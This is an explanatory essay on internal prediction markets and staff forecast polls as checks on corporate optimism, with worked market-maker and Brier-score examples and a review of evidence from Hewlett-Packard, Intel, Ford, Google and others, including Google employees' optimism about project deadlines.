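# Internal prediction markets and anonymous staff forecasts as checks on corporate optimism

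## What is an internal prediction market, and what is it meant to correct?

An internal prediction market is open only to an organisation's own people, who trade contracts that pay out according to what later happens, such as whether a product ships by the end of June or whether quarterly sales pass a stated figure. The price of a contract serves as a forecast. Companies including Hewlett-Packard and Google have run such markets. In a prediction poll, which is simpler, people state probabilities directly and are scored afterwards. Both systems let employees report what they expect without going through their managers.

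The route matters because reports tend to become more optimistic as they move up a company. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of making a launch date at 50%. Her team leader, who doesn't want to be the one to raise an alarm, describes it as a bit better than even. The head of department hears this and writes 70%. The board then reads that the launch is on track, even though nobody in the chain has told an outright lie.

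Another problem is that the official forecast, meaning the forecast or risk assessment that management adopts and acts on, often doubles as a target. The sales forecast sets the sales team's quotas, and the launch date is also a promise to customers. A team should beat a good forecast of a date about as often as it misses it, but it may usually miss a good target by a little, since people work harder toward a difficult goal. One number cannot serve as both, and a manager who lowers it to make it more accurate looks as if she is giving up on the goal.

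Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how workers' reports can shift towards the boss's opinion without anyone behaving badly. A firm wants a worker to investigate something but cannot observe how hard she has looked. Her supervisor has no objective measure of her work, so he compares her report with what he already believes. This is reasonable, because a diligent worker's answer should usually be close to his own. But once her pay depends on that comparison, she does better by guessing his opinion and shading her report towards it, so the pay that encourages her to work also encourages her to agree. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, and that the wish to conform probably leads to more centralised decisions.

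Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that firms can escape this trade-off with optimally designed contracts, which they call integrity contracts, under which the worker both makes the effort and tells the truth. Firms could in theory write such contracts, but ordinary salaries, bonuses and promotions do not much resemble them. The exchange still identifies the underlying problem, which is that the supervisor has nothing better than his own opinion to check the worker's report against. A prediction market addresses this by checking the report against what actually happens.

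The workers in Prendergast's model lean towards the boss's view, so they become optimistic only if the boss is. A boss who has already announced a launch date is very often optimistic.

### Strategic and sincere optimism

Optimism bias is a systematic tendency to assign too high a probability to outcomes that are good for the organisation. It can come from strategic optimism, where people report a better outlook than they believe, for gain or for safety, or from sincere optimism, where they believe in a better outlook than the evidence supports.

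*Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who, like the yes-man, distorts advice strategically. The adviser knows more than the decision-maker about several projects and wants nearly the same things, but ignores what the decision-maker would gain by rejecting every project. When rejecting them all is moderately attractive, the adviser recommends whichever project looks better on its face, even when another would be better for them both. A fairly small conflict of interest is therefore enough to distort advice, without bullying or fraud.

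*Groupthink* (Bénabou 2013), a study of collective denial in organisations and markets, offers the closest model of sincere optimism. The people in the model have anticipatory preferences, which means that expecting a good future makes them feel better now. They therefore have a motive to choose how they interpret and remember signals that everybody can see. An employee influenced by this motive who says that the project will ship on time is accurately reporting a belief that is itself too optimistic.

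A made-up set of figures shows why the distinction matters for everything that follows. Say that a company's official forecasts give its projects an 80% chance of finishing on time, that the same company's staff, asked anonymously, say 70%, and that 50% of the projects do finish on time. Of the 30 points of excess optimism, the anonymous forecast has removed 10. Those ten points are roughly the strategic part, the part that people stop reporting once nobody can hold it against them. The other 20 points are sincere, and anonymity does nothing to them; an anonymous survey of people who are wrong collects their error faithfully. (The split is only rough, since people can also shade an anonymous answer if they think that management will act on the total.)

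A market can also counter sincere optimism, because a few employees who see the project more clearly than their colleagues can profit by betting against them, and their bets move the price. This works only if someone inside the company has the better view and enough money or points to act on it.

### Contracts, prices and two ways to trade

A contract in an internal prediction market pays one unit if a stated outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. The unit may be a dollar or a point towards a prize. Before trading opens, the organisers set the rules for resolution, which means deciding whether the outcome occurred. For example, a contract on "The product ships by 30 June" needs a definition of "ships".

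If a contract costs 0.60 and an employee thinks the outcome is 70% likely, she expects to gain 0.10 per contract by buying, and her buying pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the outcome is only 50% likely expects to gain by selling, which pushes the price down. Trading stops at a price that is roughly a compromise between their views, so a price of 0.60 can be read as a probability of about 60%. This is only approximate because people who have more money or are more willing to take risks have more influence on the price.

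The traditional way to match the two sides is the double auction, which stock exchanges use. Buyers post the most they will pay, sellers post the least they will accept, and a trade happens when the two meet. With thousands of traders this works very well. In a company with forty participants and twenty questions, the best bid may stand at 0.45 and the lowest offer at 0.70 for days, and then there is hardly a forecast to read. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, pointed to a deeper difficulty as well: simple betting markets need several people to coordinate on the same event, and for most people joining them seems irrational. (One trader's gain is another's loss, and whoever is keen to take the other side may know something.)

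Hanson's remedy was an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and moves it as people buy or sell. His version, the logarithmic market scoring rule, builds on scoring rules, which pay a single forecaster according to the probability she gave to whatever then happened. A scoring rule is "proper" if she expects to earn the most by stating her true belief. Under the logarithmic rule, her payment rises with the logarithm of the probability she gave. Hanson let anyone replace the current forecast with a new one. The newcomer receives the payment for the new forecast and covers the payment due on the old one, so each person gains or loses only from the change they made.

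In practice users see a shop window with prices. The program keeps count of the contracts sold on each outcome, $q_1$, $q_2$ and so on, and computes a cost function

$$C = b \ln\left(\sum_i e^{q_i/b}\right)$$

where $b$ is a constant that the sponsor chooses. A trader pays the value of $C$ after the trade minus its value before, as *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) sets out. The current price of outcome $i$ is $e^{q_i/b}$ divided by the sum of all such terms, so the prices always add up to 1.

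Suppose a question has two outcomes, "on time" and "late", and $b$ is 100. Before the program has sold any contracts, both prices are 0.50 and $C$ is 100 ln 2, or 69.3. An employee who believes the chance of "on time" is 60% has to buy until $e^{q/100}$ equals 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, to bring the price to 0.60. That takes 100 ln 1.5, or about 40.5 contracts. $C$ is now 100 ln 2.5, or 91.6, so she pays the difference, about 22.3 units. Her average price is about 0.55 per contract because the price rose from 0.50 to 0.60 as she bought.

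If the product ships on time, she collects 40.5, for a profit of 18.2, and if it is late, she loses the 22.3 she paid. She thinks on-time shipping is 60% likely, so her expected profit is about 2 units, and she can place the bet without a colleague taking the other side. She stops buying at 0.60 because every further contract would cost more than she thinks it is worth. The price therefore settles at her estimate, provided she has the funds and does not mind the risk.

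If a second employee, who thinks the chance is even, then buys 40.5 contracts on "late", he pays 18.2 and the price returns to 0.50. The sponsor has taken in 40.5 units and owes 40.5 whether the project is late or not, so it breaks even. The sponsor's loss always depends only on the first and last prices, however many people traded in between. The loss is largest when traders drive the price of the right answer almost to 1. It then approaches $b$ times the logarithm of the number of outcomes, a bound derived in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design* (2009). Here that is 100 ln 2, or about 69.3 units.

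A smaller constant $b$ limits the sponsor's loss but makes the price more sensitive to each trade. With $b$ at 10, the sponsor risks only 6.9 units, but the same purchase of 40.5 contracts would move the price from 50% to 98%, so one enthusiast could dominate the forecast. With a very large $b$, the price barely moves unless somebody stakes a large sum. Other market-maker formulas do not remove this trade-off. Chen (2012) found in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* that, for a fixed limit on the loss, some designs trade more smoothly near even odds and others near the extremes, but none does better everywhere.

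The mechanism's main attraction for a company is that it still works when few people take part. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) explains that it acts as an automated market maker when there are many traders, and as a simple scoring rule for those who take part when there are hardly any.

### Prediction polls, calibration and the Brier score

Many employees have never traded anything and do not want to learn. In a prediction poll, they instead state a probability, which they can change at any time, and receive a score when the question resolves. The organisers combine the individual answers into one forecast, using a simple average or a more sophisticated weighting. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that when researchers randomly assigned forecasters to polls or markets, the best polls with the best methods of combination often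 matched or beat the markets. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* describes a project that considered both and chose a poll because the team thought it more accessible to people without trading experience. The project's platform also hid the crowd's current forecast from participants until they had made their own first forecast on the question, which is a sensible precaution in any organisation where people tend to agree with one another.

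The usual score is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The score is proper in Hanson's sense. For example, a forecaster who believes 60% expects a score of 0.24 if she says 60% and 0.28 if she says 80% to please somebody.

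Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. It can only be judged over a series of forecasts. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the events given a 70% probability should occur. Optimism bias, whether strategic or sincere, makes the stated probabilities of good outcomes consistently too high, for instance when only 60% of the projects rated "80% likely to ship on time" do so.

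Calibration alone is a weak standard. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) gives the example of a sports league without draws. A forecaster who gives every team a 50% chance in every match is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone predict who will win. Another who picks a winner in every match and is wrong 1% of the time is less well calibrated but far more useful.

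The Brier score captures the difference, because it splits into three parts. Group the forecasts by the probability stated. Let $w_k$ be the share of forecasts in group $k$, $p_k$ the probability stated there, $o_k$ the frequency with which those events happened, and $\bar{o}$ the frequency over all questions. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k w_k (p_k - o_k)^2 \; - \; \sum_k w_k (o_k - \bar{o})^2 \; + \; \bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

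The first sum is the calibration error. The second is discrimination, which measures how well the forecaster tells apart events that will happen from those that won't. Greater discrimination lowers the score. The last term measures how uncertain the questions were and is the same for every forecaster.

In a hypothetical set of 100 projects, 60 ship on time, so the last term is 0.24. A well-informed employee can sort the projects into 60 that look strong and 40 that look weak. Of these, 54 of the strong-looking projects and 6 of the weak-looking ones ship on time.

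| Stated probability of shipping on time | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for every project | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 80% for every project | 0.040 | 0 | 0.280 |
| 90% for strong projects, 15% for weak ones | 0 | 0.135 | 0.105 |
| 100% for strong projects, 35% for weak ones | 0.022 | 0.135 | 0.127 |

The forecaster in the bottom row is too optimistic about every project, but still does much better than the perfectly calibrated person who says 60% each time. Management could also correct most of the error by marking the forecasts down, if someone had recorded enough past results to work out by how much. Staff forecasts can therefore be worth having even when they are biased.

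### How well public forecasts match events

The largest test of calibration so far covers public platforms. Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University published it in *PNAS* in 2026. They used about one million resolved questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, where people trade for real money; Manifold, which runs largely on play money; and Metaculus, where people state probabilities. Events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, according to their abstract, reproduced in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026). The pattern held on each platform and in many of the twelve subject areas, over horizons from hours to years.

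According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the forecasts were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life, before most of the information had arrived. Accuracy kept improving after that, mainly because the forecasts better distinguished events that would happen from those that would not. According to the same report, the platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those involving elections.

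The technology questions come closest to the ones a company asks about its own products. On these, forecasters overestimated the chance that something new would happen, as one would expect a hopeful product team to do. The cause may well be different, though, because most people on a public platform have no product to defend.

Good calibration over a million questions can also hide errors, because overestimates in one field cancel underestimates in another. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) examined 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that calibration varies systematically. On Kalshi, the time left to run, the subject, the interaction of those two and the size of the trades together explain 87.3% of the variation. What a price of 0.70 means therefore depends on the subject and how long remains before the event. The published abstract of the Tel Aviv study is more careful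 than the preprint, *The knowability of the future*, which suggested that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed".

To test whether the forecasts are informative as well as calibrated, Decker compared the Brier scores of market prices and other available forecasts. The markets consistently beat all of them except sports betting odds, which are also market prices. He also estimated the effect of winnings from one Polymarket bet flowing into other markets, and found that in the short run the extra money changed neither prices nor accuracy. That is mildly encouraging for companies, whose internal markets usually offer small prizes, although Decker says the prospect of a bigger market may still attract people with better methods.

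None of this can establish how well employees forecast. Anyone can join a public platform, including people who have no stake in the outcome or would enjoy seeing the project fail. In an internal market, the forecasters all work for the same company and are predicting the outcome of their own work.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers of the most capable AI models are in the same position, with higher stakes. They assess the risks of their own models, and an unfavorable assessment can delay a release on which the company's income depends. Their staff probably know more about those risks than anyone outside, but they also have the strategic and sincere reasons described above to underestimate them.

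## Have employee markets beaten companies' official forecasts?

Employee markets have beaten companies' official forecasts in most published comparisons, usually by a small margin. Few comparisons exist, because they require the market's prices and the official forecast of the same quantity, which companies rarely release. Nearly all concern sales or economic statistics that became known within a few months.

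### The Hewlett-Packard trial

The best-documented case is twelve markets run inside Hewlett-Packard between October 1996 and May 1999. In *Information Aggregation Mechanisms*, Chen and Plott (2002) published the forecasts and outcomes for all twelve, so readers can check how much the markets improved on the official forecasts. Kay-Yut Chen worked at the company's research laboratories. Charles Plott, an economist at Caltech, had already used laboratory experiments to study how well markets pool scattered information.

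The first market was on the profit-sharing bonus that top management was about to announce. The other eleven were on monthly sales of particular products. Two of these forecast sales one month ahead, and the other nine forecast three months ahead because shorter forecasts were of little use to the business.

Typically 20 to 30 people from marketing and finance signed up, chosen because they seemed likely to know different things about the product, its big customers or its pricing. Chen and Plott added about five people from the research laboratories who knew little or nothing about the sales being forecast, so that the others could find someone to trade with more easily. The number who traded ranged from 7 to 26. Each participant got a short individual lesson. They also got a starting stock of cash and contracts, because the company did not want employees to lose their own money.

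A market ran for about a week, with trading only at lunchtime and from 4:30 in the afternoon until the next morning, because management did not want people trading when they had urgent work to do. Participants traded under ID numbers, so they could follow a particular trader's activity without knowing who it was. But most of them worked for the same organisation, and Chen and Plott assumed that they talked to each other as usual.

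The organisers divided the possible sales figures into eight to ten intervals and issued a contract on each, which paid one dollar if sales fell in that interval. Employees traded these contracts in a double auction. To get a single forecast, Chen and Plott averaged each contract's price over the later trades and scaled the averages to add up to 1. Suppose the contracts on 0–100, 100–200 and 200–300 units traded at 0.22, 0.55 and 0.33. Dividing each price by their sum, 1.10, gives probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. Weighting the midpoint of each interval by its probability gives a forecast of 0.2 × 50 + 0.5 × 150 + 0.3 × 250, or 160 units. Scaling was necessary because the prices in all twelve markets added up to more than the one dollar that the winning contract would pay.

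Hewlett-Packard had official forecasts for eight of the twelve events. The table uses the version of the market forecast that averages the last half of the trades.

| Market | Actual sales | Official forecast | Market forecast | Official error | Market error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A, November 1996 | 220 | 249 | 230 | +13.2% | +4.6% |
| Product B, January 1997 | 1,152 | 1,838 | 1,794 | +59.5% | +55.7% |
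| Product C, May 1997 | 1,840 | 1,681 | 1,690 | −8.6% | −8.1% |
| Product D, May 1997 | 2,210 | 1,501 | 1,512 | −32.1% | −31.6% |
| Product B, May 1997 | 128 | 90 | 97 | −29.7% | −24.5% |
| Product C, June 1997 | 2,002 | 2,084 | 1,861 | +4.1% | −7.0% |
| Product D, June 1997 | 1,788 | 1,786 | 1,746 | −0.1% | −2.3% |
| Product E, June 1997 | 166 | 119 | 125 | −28.3% | −24.9% |
| Average size of error | | | | 22.0% | 19.8% |

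(The dates are those of the trading, and the sales followed one or three months later.)

The market was closer than the official forecast in six of the eight cases. Chen and Plott wrote that it "consistently" beat the official forecasts, which is too strong for that record. The average error fell only from 22.0% to 19.8%, and about half of that improvement comes from Product A. Over the other seven events, the average error was 23.2% for the official forecasts and 22.0% for the market. The result depends slightly on the method of calculation. If all the probability in the open-ended top interval is assigned to its lower bound, the market's average error is 18.4%. Across six such variants, the p-values for the market's advantage range from 0.02 to 0.08.

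### Did the market correct the official view or share it?

The market's forecasts mostly had the same errors as the official ones. In seven of the eight cases, both forecasts were too high or both were too low, and in several they were almost identical. Product B's official forecast in January 1997 was 686 units too high, and the market's was 642 too high. For Product D in May, the official forecast was 709 units too low, and the market's was 698 too low.

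One explanation is that the traders and the official forecasters shared errors. The traders came from marketing and finance, and probably relied on much the same customer reports and past sales as the forecasters. Averaging the traders' views could cancel individual mistakes but not add information that none of them had.

The market may also have influenced the official forecast. Participants could not copy the official figure, because the company did not release it until trading had closed. But Chen and Plott mention anecdotal evidence that the official forecasters used the market's activity as an input more than once. If so, the table understates the market's contribution. Either way, the January forecast was too high. Employees collectively expected about 1,800 sales, and the company made 1,152.

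The market correctly predicted whether sales would come in above or below the official forecast in all eight cases, which is the trial's most impressive result. Chen and Plott took the market's prediction to be whichever side of the official figure its prices gave more than half of the probability. Coin tosses would have a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight right, but the eight events were not really independent, since they came from four months of trading, with three products at a time in May and June. Some of the calls were also very close. Prices in January 1997 implied a 54% probability that sales would fall below the official forecast, which was correct but gave management little warning that the forecast was 60% too high. In June the market correctly predicted that sales of Product D would exceed 1,786, but they reached only 1,788.

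Prices also gave a probability for every interval, so Chen and Plott could check calibration. Across all twelve events, the outcomes were consistent with the probabilities (p = 0.80), but a sample this small could reveal only gross miscalibration.

This trial is also hard to use as evidence about corporate optimism because Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts were too low in five of the eight cases. Chen and Plott point out that the company also used the official forecast to measure quotas and set pay, and a sales division has an obvious reason to prefer a low quota. Whatever the cause, the official forecasts erred in both directions. The trial therefore shows that employees' trades could slightly improve such forecasts, but not how well they would have corrected forecasts that were always too optimistic.

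### Siemens and Intel

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) traces empirical research on markets inside companies to Gerhard Ortner's 1998 study of markets on project deadlines at Siemens. Later writers usually say that traders there expected a software project to miss its deadline while the company's ordinary planning tools still showed it finishing on time.

If so, the market's forecast was right, but for only one project. A colleague who says that every software project will be late would also have been right, and a single outcome can't show whether a forecast came from knowledge or habitual pessimism. To measure the market's accuracy, Siemens would have needed to run it on many projects, including some that finished on time.

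Intel also used its system to forecast sales, and ran it for longer. Gillen, Plott and Shum (2017) describe the system in *A Pari-Mutuel-Like Mechanism for Information Aggregation*. It was a betting pool that, like an automated market maker, didn't need to match buyers with sellers. In pari-mutuel betting, which racecourses use, all stakes go into one pool and those who backed the winner share it. Intel's employees bet on ranges of future sales, and the way they spread their bets gave a probability for each range.

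According to *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation* (2014), an earlier version of the same study, the pool's forecasts were very accurate at short horizons and beat Intel's official forecast 59% of the time. In the published article, Gillen and colleagues report less specifically that the forecasts were "often" more accurate than Intel's own, and that they did best at short horizons and for direct sales channels.

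A win rate of 59% is modest, and it does not measure the size of the wins and losses, so a system could win more often than not and still have the larger average error. Cowgill and Zitzewitz count 46 combinations of product and period in the Intel data. If each were one independent comparison, 59% would mean 27 wins, and the pool would win at least that many about 15% of the time even if the two methods were equally good. Sales of related products in the same quarter tend to rise and fall together, so the evidence may be weaker than this suggests.

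### Ford, Google and "Firm X"

The largest body of evidence comes from markets that Ford, Google and a basic-materials conglomerate referred to as Firm X set up for their own purposes. In the published version of their study, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) report that the markets improved on expert forecasts at all three companies, by up to about 25%.

They measure accuracy by mean squared error, which, like the Brier score, averages the squared differences between forecast and outcome. The ratio in the table is the market's error divided by the expert's, so a ratio below 1 means the market was more accurate. The p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference this large if the two were equally accurate.

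| Comparison | Ratio of mean squared errors | Observations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford: weekly sales of six models | 0.742 | 78 | 0.104 |
| Google: demand for products | 0.727 | 257, from 52 markets | 0.00004 |
| Firm X: economic figures, several ranges | 0.924 | 1,330, from 185 markets | 0.002 |
| Firm X: economic figures, above or below a threshold | 0.908 | 748, from 296 markets | 0.002 |

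Squaring the errors makes the gains look larger than they would to someone using the forecasts. A 25% lower mean squared error corresponds to a typical miss about 14% smaller. At Firm X, the typical miss shrank by only 4 or 5%.

Ford provides the fairest comparison of the three. The company has long employed specialists to forecast sales because it uses their figures to order parts and plan production. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared the specialists' forecast, which came out 11 days before the week it covered, with the market price just before its release. Hardly any of the traders had access to the official number. They came from marketing, engineering and vehicle design, and the prizes were a few $100 gift cards. They still did at least as well as the specialists, which is a good result for the market.

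The Ford result also has the weakest statistics. It rests on 78 comparisons, covering six models over 13 weeks, and its p-value of 0.104 means that luck alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. A bad week for the car trade affects all six models at once, so the 78 comparisons may contain less information than 78 independent ones would. Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015) quotes both the 25% reduction and the p-value, but the Ford figures alone could not support its title.

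Cowgill and Zitzewitz also asked whether each forecast contained information that the other lacked. They ran a regression that predicted actual sales from both forecasts at once and gave each a weight. At Ford the result was approximately

$$\text{sales} = \text{constant} + 0.67 \times \text{market} + 0.38 \times \text{expert}$$

The experts' forecast had a weight of 0.38, with a standard error of 0.08. The weight would have been near zero if the market forecast had already reflected everything the experts knew. The experts therefore knew something that the traders did not, and Ford would have done best to combine the two forecasts. At Hewlett-Packard, by contrast, the official and market forecasts were often so close that combining them would have changed little.

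Google and Firm X had no formal expert forecasts of what their employees were trading on, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz reconstructed some from the way the companies had written the questions. At Google, the organisers asked the manager of a product, such as Gmail, to divide the possible number of new users into five ranges that seemed equally likely. Suppose the manager set the boundaries at 8, 9, 10 and 11 million. The midpoint of the middle range, 9.5 million, is then roughly the figure that the manager thought as likely to be too high as too low.

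Firm X sometimes used ranges in the same way. In its other markets, the organisers set a single threshold, such as a level of unemployment, and employees traded on whether the true figure would exceed it. The organisers meant the chance of that to be even, so the threshold can also be treated as a median forecast. About half of these yes-or-no markets used the previous period's figure as the threshold, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz excluded them because nobody had chosen that number as a forecast. For both companies, they used market prices from the first 24 hours of trading to limit how much traders could gain by waiting for news.

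These are weak benchmarks. The product manager was helping to write a question and may have spent ten minutes on it, while Ford's specialists forecast for a living. Cowgill and Zitzewitz acknowledge the difference in effort, but point out that the improvement at Ford, which had the most serious experts, was among the largest. That is a reasonable reply, since a weak benchmark cannot explain Ford's result. But Ford's sample is small, and the very low p-values come from comparisons with experts who put in little effort.

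Google's p-value also calls for some caution because the 257 observations come from 52 markets, about five per market, or roughly one for each range. Only one range in each market can be right, so 52 is a better guide than 257 to how many separate outcomes Google's employees had to predict.

Firm X is the least relevant of the three to corporate optimism, despite having the most data. Its employees forecast commodity prices, inflation and unemployment, which they couldn't control and for which they could read outside forecasts. Google's employees forecast demand for products their colleagues had made. Their forecasts did better than the product managers' ranges, even though Google's markets as a whole were biased towards outcomes that were good for the company.

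### Who ran the trials, and on what

The economist Koleman Strumpf wrote in his introduction to The Journal of Prediction Markets' *Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets* (2009) that more than a hundred companies had run internal markets by then. The comparisons above with official or expert forecasts come from five companies. Strumpf also noted that the enthusiastic press reports usually rested on one or two case studies. A company whose market did badly has little reason to share its data with an economist, so the published results are probably better than those of the typical market.

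The researchers were also close to their subject. Plott helped to design the Hewlett-Packard mechanism and then co-wrote the Intel study. Cowgill worked at Google from 2003 to 2009 and was in the group that created its markets, and Zitzewitz was a visiting scientist there for part of 2008. These ties do not make their figures wrong, and both pairs of authors published numbers that weaken their own case. But organisers choose which questions to run and which trials to write up, and outsiders cannot repeat the trials. Werner (2016), in *Evaluating prediction markets for internal control applications*, complained that company trials tend to lack transparency and reproducibility. He ran his own experiment at a university instead, where students traded on the average grades of twelve courses.

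Sempere, Yagudin and Lifland (2021), in *Prediction markets in the corporate setting*, a review for the lending company Upstart, concluded that the academic consensus seems to overstate the benefits of prediction markets. They advised against internal markets in most cases and generally preferred other forecasting methods. Their scepticism does not contradict the accuracy figures, because it is partly about the practical difficulties of running a market, which can outweigh a small gain in accuracy over the official forecast.

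It is also unclear how much of the gain came from trading. Hewlett-Packard's market also differed from its official process by asking a chosen group of people, paying them for accuracy and hiding their names, all of which a company could do with a prediction poll. Experiments usually compare markets with the Delphi method, in which people forecast separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, a dissertation, found in a field experiment that markets and the Delphi method performed equally well on long-term questions. In the laboratory, markets did no better overall than Delphi or ordinary meetings, and participants found them harder to use and discounted their results more often. Healy and colleagues (2010) found that a repeated poll beat the double auction in small groups with complicated information, conditions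 similar to those in most company markets.

All the comparisons with official or expert forecasts used questions with numerical answers that came soon and in large numbers, an advantage unrelated to the mechanism. Ford's traders learned each week how many trucks the company had sold, and Hewlett-Packard's traders had years of sales records to start from. Under those conditions, people can learn to forecast and researchers can check whether they have learned.

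Even a good record on such questions would not show that a market gives early warning. Werner argued that a manager who wants to detect risks needs a price that moves when something goes wrong, and that an accurate forecast does not guarantee this. Chen and Plott found no significant trend in the forecasts during trading at Hewlett-Packard, and suspected that the traders had pooled their knowledge early on. Each market lasted a week and closed well before the sales it concerned, so the trial could not test how prices would have responded as a project deteriorated over several months.

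An AI developer faces some similar questions, such as whether a safety evaluation will finish before the planned release date or how many security incidents the company will record next quarter. The company evidence suggests that staff forecasts would be somewhat more accurate than official ones on these questions. There is no comparable record of past outcomes for the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, and the sales trials can't be used to estimate how much a market would help there.

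## How optimistic were Google's employees about their own projects?

Google's employees were far too optimistic about whether projects would finish on time, but not measurably so about demand for the company's products. On questions with two possible answers, the answer that was better for Google traded at an average price of 46% and came true only about 20% of the time. The bias was largest in 2005, when the markets were new, and shrank afterwards.

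The detailed figures come from two drafts of one research project. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) covers only Google's markets. Cowgill and Zitzewitz included that work in their 2013 draft on three companies, which was published in 2015. The two drafts disagree in places. The abstract also changed before publication. The 2013 version reports an optimism bias at both Google and Ford, while the published version mentions one only at Google.

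### What the employees bet on

A group of employees started the markets in April 2005 in their "20% time", the part of the week Google let engineers spend on their own ideas. By the end of September 2007, 1,463 people had made 70,706 trades on 270 questions. The markets were open to the whole company, but fewer than a quarter of the 6,425 employees with an account ever traded. Those who did were more likely than their colleagues to be programmers and to belong to the internal mailing lists on investing and poker, and they had worked at Google for longer.

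At the start of each quarter, every trader received the same amount of a play currency called Goobles. At the end, the organisers turned each trader's Goobles into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 in total, or about $25 to $100 per active trader. The raffle gave people less reason to gamble than a prize for the best forecaster would, because each extra Gooble added the same small chance of a prize. If only the top trader wins, the sensible plan is to stake everything on long shots, since second place wins nothing.

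Employees traded in a double auction with no automated market maker, although several wrote programs to trade for them, and one of these programs took part in about half of all trades. A trader could also exchange one Gooble for a set of contracts, one on each possible answer, and sell the ones she did not want. Betting that a project would be late was therefore as easy as betting that it would succeed.

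About a third of the questions were for fun, such as how critics would rate the new *Star Wars* film, and about a fifth concerned outside events that might affect Google. Most of the rest were about the company's own performance, especially its quarterly goals, which Google calls Objectives and Key Results. Employees could bet on how many users Gmail would have, how well Google Talk's sound quality would score, or whether chat would launch inside Gmail by the end of the quarter. The markets covered more than 60% of the company-wide goals, and Google left out those too sensitive to show everyone.

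Google's managers wanted the markets to produce forecasts and to remind staff how much the goals mattered. They put the prices on the home page of the company's intranet, so anyone who wanted a project to look healthy had a large audience.

### How to find optimism in a price

The researchers counted answers that meant high demand, high quality or on-time completion as good for Google. They scored the best answer to each question +1 and the worst −1, with any others spaced evenly between them. They excluded the fun questions and a few business questions where people could disagree about which answer was good, such as whether Apple would launch a computer with an Intel chip. This left 157 questions and 37,910 trades.

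For each trade they then calculated the return to expiry, which is the contract's final payout minus the trade price. A contract bought at 0.40 returns +0.60 if its outcome occurs and −0.40 if it does not. If 40% of such contracts pay out, the average return is 0.4 × 0.60 − 0.6 × 0.40, or zero. A negative average return on the good answers means that traders were optimistic and paid too much for them.

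The 2008 draft gives these averages:

| Contract | Trades | Average price | Average payoff | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers: better for Google | 4,556 | 0.456 | 0.199 | −0.256 |
| Two answers: worse for Google | 4,467 | 0.563 | 0.790 | +0.227 |
| Five answers: best for Google | 5,592 | 0.244 | 0.270 | +0.027 |
| Five answers: middle | 5,539 | 0.296 | 0.179 | −0.118 |
| Five answers: worst for Google | 4,543 | 0.162 | 0.236 | +0.074 |

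Somebody who bought 100 of the contracts in the first row at the average price would have paid 45.6 Goobles and got back 19.9, a loss of more than half. A colleague who bought 100 contracts on the worse answers would have paid 56.3 and got back 79.0. The standard error on the first return is 6.3 points, so the true bias could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 38 points.

The 20% is an average over trades, so it is not quite the share of goals that Google met. A question with 500 trades counts ten times as much as one with 50, and there were only about 50 two-answer questions in all. If employees traded most heavily on a few famous failures, the figure would be too low.

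Google advised its teams to set goals that they would meet about 65% of the time. If the goals in these markets followed that advice, the company expected 65% of them to be met, employees' trading prices implied 46%, and about 20% were met. The employees' estimate was therefore 19 points below the company's expectation but still about 26 points too high. The comparison is loose, because 65% was a rule for setting goals and nobody recorded an official forecast for each one. It does suggest that employees discounted the company's targets, but by much too little.

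On questions with five possible answers, which typically asked for a number such as Gmail's user count, traders made a different mistake. They clearly overestimated the chance of an ordinary result, pricing the middle answer at 30% when it turned out to be right 18% of the time. The answer that was best for Google was, if anything, slightly underpriced.

### Deadlines were the problem

In the 2013 draft, Cowgill and Zitzewitz measured optimism bias separately for each kind of question. They regressed each contract's return on its optimism score, controlling for how far its price was from an even split between the answers. A coefficient of −0.10 means that the most optimistic answer was priced about 10 points too high and the least optimistic about 10 points too low.

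| Topic | Questions | Coefficient on optimism | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project completion | 38 | −0.239 | 0.068 |
| Product quality | 22 | −0.085 | 0.083 |
| Demand for products | 51 | −0.039 | 0.046 |
| External news | 42 | +0.109 | 0.052 |
| All 157 questions | 157 | −0.103 | 0.041 |

On-time completion was overpriced by about 24 points, while the estimates for quality and demand are too close to zero to count as evidence of bias. Employees expected external news to turn out worse for Google than it did. The published article appears to have the same ranking, since *Prediction markets*, a textbook chapter on corporate forecasting, quotes the article's finding that the bias was strongest for project completion.

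The result for external news is a useful comparison because Google's employees traded on the same system for the same prizes. They were too pessimistic about external news but too optimistic about their colleagues' deadlines. A generally optimistic workforce would have been too optimistic about both.

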